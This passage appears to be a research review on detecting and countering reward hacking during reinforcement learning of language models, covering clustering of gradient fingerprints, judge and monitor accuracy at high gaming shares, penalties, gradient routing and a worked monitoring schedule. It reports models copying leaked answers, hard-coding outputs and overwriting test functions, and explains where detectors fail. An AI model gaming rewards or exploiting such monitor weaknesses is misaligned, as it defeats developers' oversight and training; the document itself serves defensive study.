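The earlier estimates of the honest share on maths assumed that F1 treats honest episodes as the positive class. Wang, Pham and colleagues don't say which class is positive, and they describe their detection score as higher for honest responses in one passage and as the probability of gaming in another. The gaming shares implied by each choice of positive class can be used to check the assumption.

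| Training step | Gaming share if F1 counts honest episodes | Gaming share if F1 counts gamed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | 42% | 52% |
| 15 | 60% | 42% |
| 20 | 95% | 55% |

Gaming rose during training and reached 92% at step 20, so only the first reading makes sense. The F1 score on maths is almost certainly for detecting honest episodes.

The F1 scores on code probably measure detection of gamed episodes, not honest ones. The better code group was at most 59% honest, so even if it had contained every honest episode, its F1 for honest episodes couldn't have exceeded 0.74, yet the study reports about 0.80. The study also reports about 0.6 for truncation and about 0.1 for the chain-of-thought monitor on code, close to the scores Wang, Joshi and colleagues had published for detecting gaming. If the code scores count gamed episodes, they aren't comparable with the maths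 scores. They are also less impressive than they look, because a rule that flags every episode has an F1 of about 0.90 when 81% of episodes are gamed.

The makeup of the groups is better evidence that k-means still separated gaming from honest episodes fairly well on code. At step 300, when 81% of episodes were gaming and 19% were honest, one group was 56% honest and the other 9%. The first group must therefore have contained about a fifth of the episodes and roughly 60% of the honest ones.

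The maths groups at step 20 also look better than an F1 of 0.16 suggests, since one was 47% honest and the other 4.5%. If 92% of the episodes were gamed, groups with those honest shares would contain about 8% and 92% of the episodes, and F1 would be about 0.48 rather than 0.16. If the groups were equal in size, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that the more honest group was only 9% honest. The F1 score and the group percentages probably come from different episodes or different runs of the clustering. The explanation about balanced groups fits the F1 score but not the percentages, so it remains uncertain whether the fingerprints stopped separating honest from gamed episodes when 92% were gamed.

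### Methods with labels at high gaming shares

All three clustering methods scored poorly at step 20. Clusters of hidden states scored 0.20. Clusters of text embeddings scored 0.15, the same as a rule that labels every episode honest. The classifier trained on labelled hidden states scored an F1 of 0.52. That is a good result if the F1 is also for the honest class, since only 8% of episodes are honest, but it is close to guessing if the F1 is an average over both classes.

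Labels should help at high gaming shares, because a classifier's boundary doesn't move when the mixture changes. The activation monitor that Wilhelm and colleagues trained on labelled extremes did about as well on models fine-tuned with 90% hacking data as on those with 50%. On the fully hacked models, it scored 0.90 for Falcon, 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen, with no collapse like the one at step 20. However, a monitor that flags nearly everything also scores well when most responses are hacks, so these results are weaker evidence than they would be at a low share.

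### How well the shares are known

The final gaming shares in the gradient-fingerprint study are well supported. After reinforcement learning continued without repair, the maths model answered 67.9% of problems correctly with the leak and 5.7% under the counterfactual test. So about 8% of its successes didn't depend on the leak, which matches the stated gaming share of 92%. On code, the accuracies were 81.9% and 16.2%, which imply a gaming share of 80%.

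Earlier in training, the figures disagree. Three estimates of the maths gaming share at step 10 are possible:

| Basis of the estimate | Gaming share |
|---|---|
| Numbers of gamed and honest responses in the comparison of response lengths | 18% |
| Accuracy with the leak and under the counterfactual test | 27% |
| F1 score and the honest share of each group | 42% |

The logic data have a similar problem. The comparison of response lengths covers 226 gamed and 32 honest responses at step 5 (88% gamed), and 201 gamed and 47 honest responses at step 10 (81% gamed). But the study's plot shows gaming rising during training and reaching only 78% at step 30.

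The unequal group sizes affect how to read the detection scores, because F1 depends heavily on how common each class is, although Wang, Pham and colleagues say the imbalance doesn't affect their analysis. On logic, 12% of the episodes at step 5 are honest, and the F1 is 0.83. That would be excellent if honest episodes are the positive class, but if gamed episodes are, it is lower than the 0.93 from flagging every episode as gamed. The study therefore doesn't reliably show how detection performance changes with the share of gamed episodes. A proper test would use the same model and pool of episodes throughout and vary only that share.

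### When no honest episodes remain

By the end of training with the leak, about 8% of the maths model's successes counted as honest. The honest mechanism may have been even rarer, because the counterfactual test also counts episodes as honest when the model copied an answer it could have worked out.

If every episode were gamed, k-means would still return two groups, perhaps copied geometry answers and copied algebra answers. A judge asked to choose the more honest group would choose one of them, and a filter would keep only gamed episodes. Developers can guard against this by requiring the chosen group to meet a minimum standard, not just do better than the other. For example, they could run a counterfactual test on 30 episodes from the group and reject it if most of them fail. That test involves changing a suspected loophole. If developers don't suspect one, they would have to rely on a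 judge, and GPT-5.3 rated 31% of its sample from the nearly all-gamed maths group as honest.

Developers could also add honest responses for contrast, taking them from an earlier checkpoint or from a model trained in an environment without the loophole, and compute their internal records with the current model. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did something similar when they tested truncation, mixing responses from a gaming model and a non-gaming one to the same prompts. But an algorithm might then separate the responses by which model wrote them. The current model would assign higher probability to its own phrasing than to another model's, which alone would change the gradients.

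Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters less by this stage, because the useful time to intervene is before gaming takes over. That is reasonable if developers check throughout training, but less reassuring if they first examine the model after the run has finished, or if the model learned to game in an earlier run.

### A tolerance for bad reasons

ARC proposed a rule for anomaly detection that allows for some bad behaviour in the reference data. Suppose an outcome, such as a rewarded answer, can arise for $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the cases. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones together account for no more than a small share $\varepsilon$. Any set of reasons $S$ that covers the rest is then "plausibly good":

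$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The rule flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it. When each case has a single reason, a plausibly good set can omit reason $k$ only if that reason's share, $p_k$, is at most $\varepsilon$, so the rule flags every case whose reason has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less.

Suppose there are four reasons for success on a set of maths problems. Three are honest methods, which account for 60%, 25% and 10% of the successes, and the fourth is copying, which accounts for 5%. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 95% of the successes. It can leave out copying but none of the honest methods, so the rule flags only the copied answers.

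Suppose copying becomes more common and the shares of the three honest methods shrink in proportion. Developers can either raise $\varepsilon$ as copying grows or leave it at 5%.

| Share of copying | Shares of the honest methods | Flagged if $\varepsilon$ equals the share of copying | Flagged if $\varepsilon$ stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60%, 25%, 10% | Copying | Copying |
| 15% | 54%, 22%, 9% | Copying and the rarest honest method | Nothing |
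| 60% | 25%, 11%, 4% | Everything | The rarest honest method |

Raising $\varepsilon$ lets the rule keep flagging copying, but it also flags more and more honest work. In this example, the rarest honest method is flagged once copying reaches about 10%, the next at about 21% and the most common at about 39%. After that, the rule flags every success, so it can't distinguish copying from honest work. The share of copying at which the rule fails depends on how varied the honest work is, and it can be well below one half.

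Leaving $\varepsilon$ at 5% is worse. When copying reaches 15%, it is too common to leave out, so the rule classifies it as normal. At 60%, the rule passes every copied answer and flags only unusual honest solutions.

ARC gives an extreme example of the same weakness. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, but a diamond can stay on camera for a billion equally common innocent reasons, the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considered such false alarms mild and manageable. They may be for its purpose, since it assumed carefully prepared training data in which tampering is extremely rare, but rewarded episodes from a run with a loophole don't meet that condition.

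The rule flags several small loopholes more easily than one large one. If gaming makes up 15% of successes but consists of three unrelated loopholes at 5% each, a tolerance of 5% still flags all three, because the rule can leave out each one separately. K-means with two groups, by contrast, has more trouble when gaming takes several forms.

### Why one half is a limit

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single extreme value can do this to an average, but the median can withstand bad data in just under half the episodes. If honest episodes score about 1 and gamed ones about 9, the median of 100 episodes is still about 1 when 49 are gamed, but about 9 when 51 are.

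Without further assumptions, no estimation method is reliable once gaming reaches half of the episodes. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain why with a symmetrical example. Half the data are real, and the other half have the same distribution shifted far to one side, so nothing in the data shows which half is real. Deciding which group of episodes is the gaming one is the same problem.

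List-decodable learning gets around this limit by returning a short list of at most $m$ candidates instead of a single answer, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. In the symmetrical case, a list of two is enough. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is good, the list can be as short as about $1/\alpha$. Intuitively, the good data must form a group containing a share $\alpha$ of all the data, and at most $1/\alpha$ groups of that size can fit without overlapping. If 8% of episodes are honest, that is about 12 candidates.

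This works even if the other 92% of the data are chosen to mislead. Bad data that resemble the good data can shift the estimate only slightly, and bad data that would shift it a lot are different enough to form a separate group.

A developer can then use a small amount of trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and estimate that the number of checked examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so choosing among 12 candidates would take about 3.6 times as many as choosing between two. Here, the checked examples would be episodes that someone has confirmed to be honest. At an honest share of 8%, the developer would need to read about 60 rewarded episodes, picked at random, to find five honest ones.

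The guarantee weakens as good data become rarer. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the good data in any direction. When more than half the data are good, the methods in *Learning from Untrusted Data* estimate their average to within an error proportional to $\sigma$. At or below half, the error grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

so it is about 2.5 times as large at 8% as at 50%. The distance needed between groups to sort individual points accurately grows in the same way. Honest episodes on many different topics also have a large $\sigma$, which makes both requirements harder to meet.

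Trusted examples can pick the best candidate from a list, but they can't make that candidate more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough too. The approach is attractive because it can take far fewer trusted examples than there are dimensions. Gradient fingerprints have 1,024 dimensions, and few developers would want to check that many episodes by hand.

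These results concern specially designed algorithms, which nobody appears to have applied to reward hacking, but the general strategy also applies to ordinary clustering. Developers can keep every group that is large enough to be the honest one, then use a few trusted episodes to identify which one is. They don't have to assume that honest episodes are the majority or the minority. If the model has no honest episodes left, this strategy fails, as do all the others.

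### Judges that look for outliers

A language model judge's accuracy can also depend on gaming being rare. In the benchmark of coding transcripts, judges were better at identifying the type of gaming when most of the batch was honest. Deshpande and colleagues used batches of one, five or ten transcripts, with honest shares of 25%, 50% and 90%, so a batch of ten had one gamed transcript at the highest honest share and seven or eight at the lowest.

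GPT-5.2's match rate, an F1 score for naming the right type of gaming, was the least affected by the mixture. The match rate also varied with batch size. It was between 0.35 and 0.41 for single transcripts, rose by about 35% with batches of five, and gained little more with batches of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited the most from comparing transcripts when detecting whether a transcript was gamed at all, improving by 34 percentage points between single transcripts and batches of ten.

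Deshpande and colleagues suggest that gaming stands out to the judge against honest transcripts, and that too many gamed ones dilute the signal. They also instructed the judge to compare the transcripts and identify "outliers exhibiting reward hacking", which may have contributed. When three quarters of a batch is gamed, the gamed transcripts aren't outliers, so a judge that follows the instructions literally could overlook them.

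Developers can control what a judge sees and is told more easily than they can control the gaming share. They could give the judge that names the groups honest transcripts from other tasks alongside the suspect ones, and instructions that don't mention outliers. The match rate measures how well judges identify the type of gaming, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence of how often they would choose the wrong group.

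### Why reversing the score isn't enough

The size rule treats common behaviour as normal, so developers who know that gaming's share has passed one half can correct it by reversing its scores. Reversal may not work for anomaly scores in general, because they can rate normal cases as more anomalous than true anomalies for reasons unrelated to how common the anomalies are.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, trained anomaly detectors on nine of the ten classes in an image dataset and treated the remaining class as the anomaly. They repeated this for every class with three standard detectors, which score an image by its distance from normal examples, how sparse its neighbourhood is, or how easily random cuts isolate it. They counted how often the AUC fell below 0.5, which means the detector rated the anomalies as more normal than the normal images.

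| Dataset | Neighbours from another class | Inverted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), raw pixels | 24% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned representation | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), raw pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, learned representation | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs), raw pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette, learned representation | 84% | 50% |

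The second column measures overlap as the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. Where classes overlapped heavily, close to half of the scores were inverted. An anomalous class can lie near the middle of the normal data, while some unusual normal images lie near the edge. Reversing the scores would fix the detector for one class and break it for another, and someone looking for an unknown anomaly doesn't know which case applies.

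The same could happen whatever share of the episodes is gamed. Copied answers may look alike and sit near the centre of the records, while an ingenious honest proof sits far from it. A distance-based score would then flag the proof even if only 5% of the episodes were gamed. Ascárate and colleagues propose checking how much the two groups overlap before trusting such scores. This check requires labels, which developers could get from a run with a planted loophole. They could then measure how often a gamed episode's nearest neighbours are honest.

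## Acting on the groups during training

Clustering works best while gaming and honest episodes are both common, and that period can be short. Developers therefore need to decide before the run how often to cluster and what to do if a gaming group appears.

### How much time there is

*SimHack* has the largest set of evidence on timing, from 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on coding problems. The runs cover 33 combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings. *SimHack* counts gaming as starting at the first step where at least half of all responses exploit the loophole.

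That is late for clustering, which uses only rewarded episodes. If the model games a share $H$ of its attempts and honestly solves a share $C$, the gaming share is roughly

$$p = \frac{H}{H + C}$$

With $C$ at 20%, gaming makes up half of the rewarded episodes when $H$ reaches 20% and 71% when $H$ reaches 50%.

Sampling more responses per problem tended to make gaming start earlier, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up and earn reward. Putting easy problems first also made it start earlier, perhaps because the hard problems left for the end produce few honest successes to compete with gaming. Developers who do either should cluster more often. They can also use the simulator to choose a safer problem order in advance. Four orderings selected this way delayed the onset of gaming by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

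The size of a suspicious group doesn't reliably predict whether it will grow. When the weaker check covered only the printed examples, most programs that passed only those examples were ordinary incorrect solutions. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate training.

When gaming appears also depends on the kind of flaw in the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces six kinds of gaming. Models tended to exploit a grader's bias towards a certain tone or wording early, and a bias towards self-praise later. Finding no gaming early in training is therefore not a reason to stop checking for it.

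### A warning before gaming becomes common

A model may learn how a flawed grader works before it exploits the flaw often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the program would pass a limited test, and what trick would explain the difference. Two other language models scored the answers.

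Scores for the three questions passed a set threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained gaming, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. A combined score gave roughly 40 steps' warning. It also added information beyond the current hack rate. When a checkpoint had a hack rate below 5% but a high combined score, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%.

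This measure needs example programs that exploit a known flaw, so it can't replace clustering when the loophole is unknown. But the study helps to set the interval between clusterings. If honest successes stay roughly constant, the ratio of gamed to honest episodes grows in proportion to the hack rate. That ratio has to grow 19-fold for the gaming share to rise from 5% to 50%. At the speed of those high-scoring checkpoints, that growth would take about 30 steps or less. After onset, the hack rate rose more slowly, from 25% to about 40% in 16 steps, and at that speed the same growth would take about 100 steps. Clustering every 10 steps would give developers at least two or three chances to notice the gaming.

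It would be too slow for the leaked maths answers, where the gaming share was already around 39% at step 5. The first few clusterings need to be closer together, and the first should come before reinforcement learning starts.

Even then, a model that rarely games may be primed to learn gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% cheated. The models almost never gamed at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps, several that had not gamed without this fine-tuning learned to do so. Two of them peaked at gaming rates of 80% to 90%. Developers should therefore check the fine-tuning data as well as the first checkpoint.

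### Dropping or penalising suspect episodes

Dropping a suspect episode removes its effect on training, whereas penalising it can make similar responses less likely.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared such interventions by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medium and hard coding problems. The prompt names the function that will check the program and, as in one of the *SimHack* environments, the model can replace that function with its own version. The reward is also the same, with 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 16 problems, and they ran every setting for 400 steps with ten random seeds. They counted a run as gaming if gamed responses came to outnumber correct ones, that is, if the gaming share passed one half. They also counted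 runs in which correct answers had largely disappeared.

An earlier trial in the same environment tested interventions with perfect labels, using three seeds and 200 steps. Without intervention, the trained models gamed about 79% of test responses. Penalising every gamed episode kept this near zero, and dropping every one kept it to 0.9%. However, in the runs that dropped episodes, the model tried to replace the tests more and more often. Some of those attempts accompanied correct programs, so the episodes counted as honest and earned full reward. Longer runs might well have gone worse. Clustering by mechanism could do better because it might group those episodes with the gamed ones, but nobody appears to have tested this.

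Realistic detectors did much worse in the ten-seed study. All the runs without intervention ended up gaming, as did most runs with penalties from a classifier on the model's activations or from a language model judge. Dropping flagged episodes did not reliably prevent gaming either. Simulated detectors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Clustering errors are unlikely to be random, since they may depend on topic or difficulty, so accuracy measured before training could overstate how well penalties would work. A signal used as a training target may also stop tracking what it originally measured.

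Some simple arithmetic shows how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose the detector catches a share $a$ of gamed episodes and wrongly flags a share $b$ of honest successes, the model honestly solves a share $s$ of problems, and each flagged episode loses $c$ points. Gaming then earns $3.5 - ac$ on average, and honest attempts earn $0.5 + 3s - bcs$. Gaming pays less only if

$$c > \frac{3(1-s)}{a - bs}$$

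The earlier estimates for the leaked maths problems at step 5 imply that clustering caught about 72% of gamed episodes and wrongly flagged about 26% of honest ones. The table assumes that clustering is equally accurate on the coding problems and gives the smallest penalty that would then be sufficient.

| Honest solve rate | Detector with 90% accuracy | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 4.2 |
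| 20% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 35% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 49% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The standard penalty in the benchmark was 3. With a 90% accurate detector, that is enough to make gaming score lower than honest attempts only if the honest solve rate is above about 11%. On problems that the model never solves, gaming averages 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer. This probably explains why one of three runs in the earlier trial still turned to gaming with such a detector. With clustering, a penalty of 3 would be enough only on fairly easy problems.

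Larger penalties can also harm training. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, the model collapsed into giving mostly wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Training on easier problems reduced and delayed gaming, even without a detector. When the starting solve rate was 49% instead of 20%, only 60% of runs without intervention ended up gaming, and across settings gaming began about 70 steps later on average. This doesn't contradict *SimHack*'s result on easy-first ordering, because that ordering keeps the hard problems in the training set and concentrates them at the end.

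### Confining what the model learns from suspect episodes

Another response leaves the reward unchanged. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of neurons to a model. Ordinary episodes update both sets, but flagged episodes update only the second, which the researchers delete after training. During training, the model also learns from separate problems that have no loophole, with the second set switched off.

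They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model in the *Countdown-Code* environment, with a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of gaming. Penalties eliminated that kind, but the model then used another kind in about 26% of episodes. With the removable neurons, the model gamed up to 38% of episodes during training, but almost none after they deleted the neurons. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

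In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the kinds of gaming that the detector couldn't recognise never became common, perhaps because the recognised kind still earned full reward. This is promising for clustering, which may also find one loophole and miss others. But they used a detector written for a known exploit. Clustering would also send some honest episodes to the removable neurons, and deleting those neurons could remove useful skills. The method also needs a trustworthy second environment.

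### When honest answers still teach gaming

Filtering can fail even if every remaining answer is honest. In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simple coding problems whose prompts included one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it did so in 28% of responses. They then kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on these 146 examples with the instruction removed from the prompts.

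The fine-tuned model gamed more than the original on new problems of the same kind. It gamed nearly as much as a model trained only on gamed responses with the instruction left in. Training on honest responses while keeping the instruction reduced gaming.

One explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the honest responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training a model on responses written under an instruction, without showing it the instruction, may also teach it to act as if the instruction were always there.

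A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't visibly express it. This mostly happens between models with the same origin. The filtered responses led to more gaming than ordinary training in every other OpenAI model tested, although gaming still fell overall in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed often. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

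The experiment suggests that, when filtering by cluster, passing a counterfactual test isn't enough to make an episode safe to train on. A record of the whole response might separate honest answers with test-focused reasoning from other honest answers, but it might also group them together. A developer who removes a leaked answer from the prompts and then trains on the old responses is changing the context much as the researchers did. Sampling new responses after repairing the prompts would be safer.

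### Repairing the environment or stopping the run

Once developers know about a flaw, the most direct response is to fix it, but fixing only some flaws may just redirect the gaming to the others. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about step 180, when its hack rate was around 40%, and fixed two of the three flaws. Sixty steps later, the hack rate was between 49% and 61%, depending on which flaw remained, and 85% to 91% of the gaming used that flaw.

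Switching to the full tests reduced the hack rate to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but barely changed the model's ability to explain the exploits. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

Repairing the environment and continuing from the latest checkpoint is therefore risky if other tasks may contain similar flaws. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint takes more compute but removes some of what the model has learned about gaming. In this study, the model could explain the exploits about 60 steps before sustained gaming began, so a checkpoint from just before the visible rise in gaming would already have contained that knowledge.

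If developers can identify the loophole, the best choice is probably to pause training, fix the loophole and restart from well before gaming appeared. If they can't, dropping the suspect group is reasonable while they investigate. This can produce better training data, as the fingerprint-filtered retraining showed, but gaming may continue to spread through the episodes it misses. Penalties based on clusters have the weakest support.

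### A worked schedule for one run

Suppose a developer trains a small model on coding problems for 400 steps, with 256 attempts per step and an initial solve rate of 20%. Ten steps produce 2,560 attempts and about 512 rewarded episodes. If 5% of those were gamed, there would be about 26 gamed episodes, which is probably close to the minimum for a useful group.

At the running time that Wang, Pham and colleagues report, computing gradient fingerprints for all 512 could take about a day at each checkpoint. An average training run with the larger *SimHack* model used about 49 GPU-hours in total. A sensible schedule would therefore use cheaper records for routine checks:

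1. **Before training.** Cluster about 500 rewarded episodes from the starting model as a baseline. Plant a loophole in a disposable copy and note the range of gaming shares at which clustering finds it.
2. **At steps 2, 5 and 10.** Sample enough extra responses to reach about 500 rewarded episodes, then check them in the same way as at later checkpoints.
3. **Every 10 steps after that.** Pool the rewarded episodes since the last check with the baseline ones. Compute averaged activations for all of them with the current checkpoint and sort them into about eight groups. Log each group's share of the old and new episodes, and have a judge read 10 random new episodes from each group.
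4. **If a group looks suspicious or grows quickly.** Compute gradient fingerprints for the new episodes and sort them into two groups. Have a person read some from each and guess the loophole, then run a counterfactual test on 30 random episodes per group.

If the two groups contain shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ of the episodes, and shares $f_A$ and $f_B$ of the tested episodes fail, the estimated gaming share is

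$$\hat{p} = q_A f_A + q_B f_B$$

An invented log might look like this:

| Step | Rewarded episodes | Group sizes (A, B) | Failures in A | Failures in B | Estimated gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 560 | 55%, 45% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2% |
| 60 | 620 | 58%, 42% | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 6% |
| 70 | 700 | 70%, 30% | 2 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 17% |
| 80 | 980 | 52%, 48% | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 49% |

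At step 70, the groups differ clearly enough for the developer to act. The developer would probably have no loophole to test before then, so the rows for steps 50 and 60 come from going back to saved episodes once the loophole is known. The row for step 80 shows what the developer loses by waiting for one more check. In the precursor study, the model could explain exploits after about 63% of the steps it took to reach sustained gaming. 63% of 70 steps is about 44, so the developer might repair the tests and restart from step 40 or earlier. The proportion comes from one study, so this is only a rough guide.

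Several signs suggest that the groups are no longer trustworthy:

- Many episodes change groups when the developer changes the random seed.
- Length, topic or difficulty predicts the groups almost perfectly.
- The judge strongly prefers one group, but both fail the counterfactual test about equally often.
- Most of the tested episodes in the supposedly honest group fail.
- The estimated gaming share moves outside the range in which clustering found the planted loophole.
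- Episodes with known labels from earlier checks start to fall into the wrong group.
- Reward keeps rising while scores on a trusted test stay flat, yet no suspicious group is growing.
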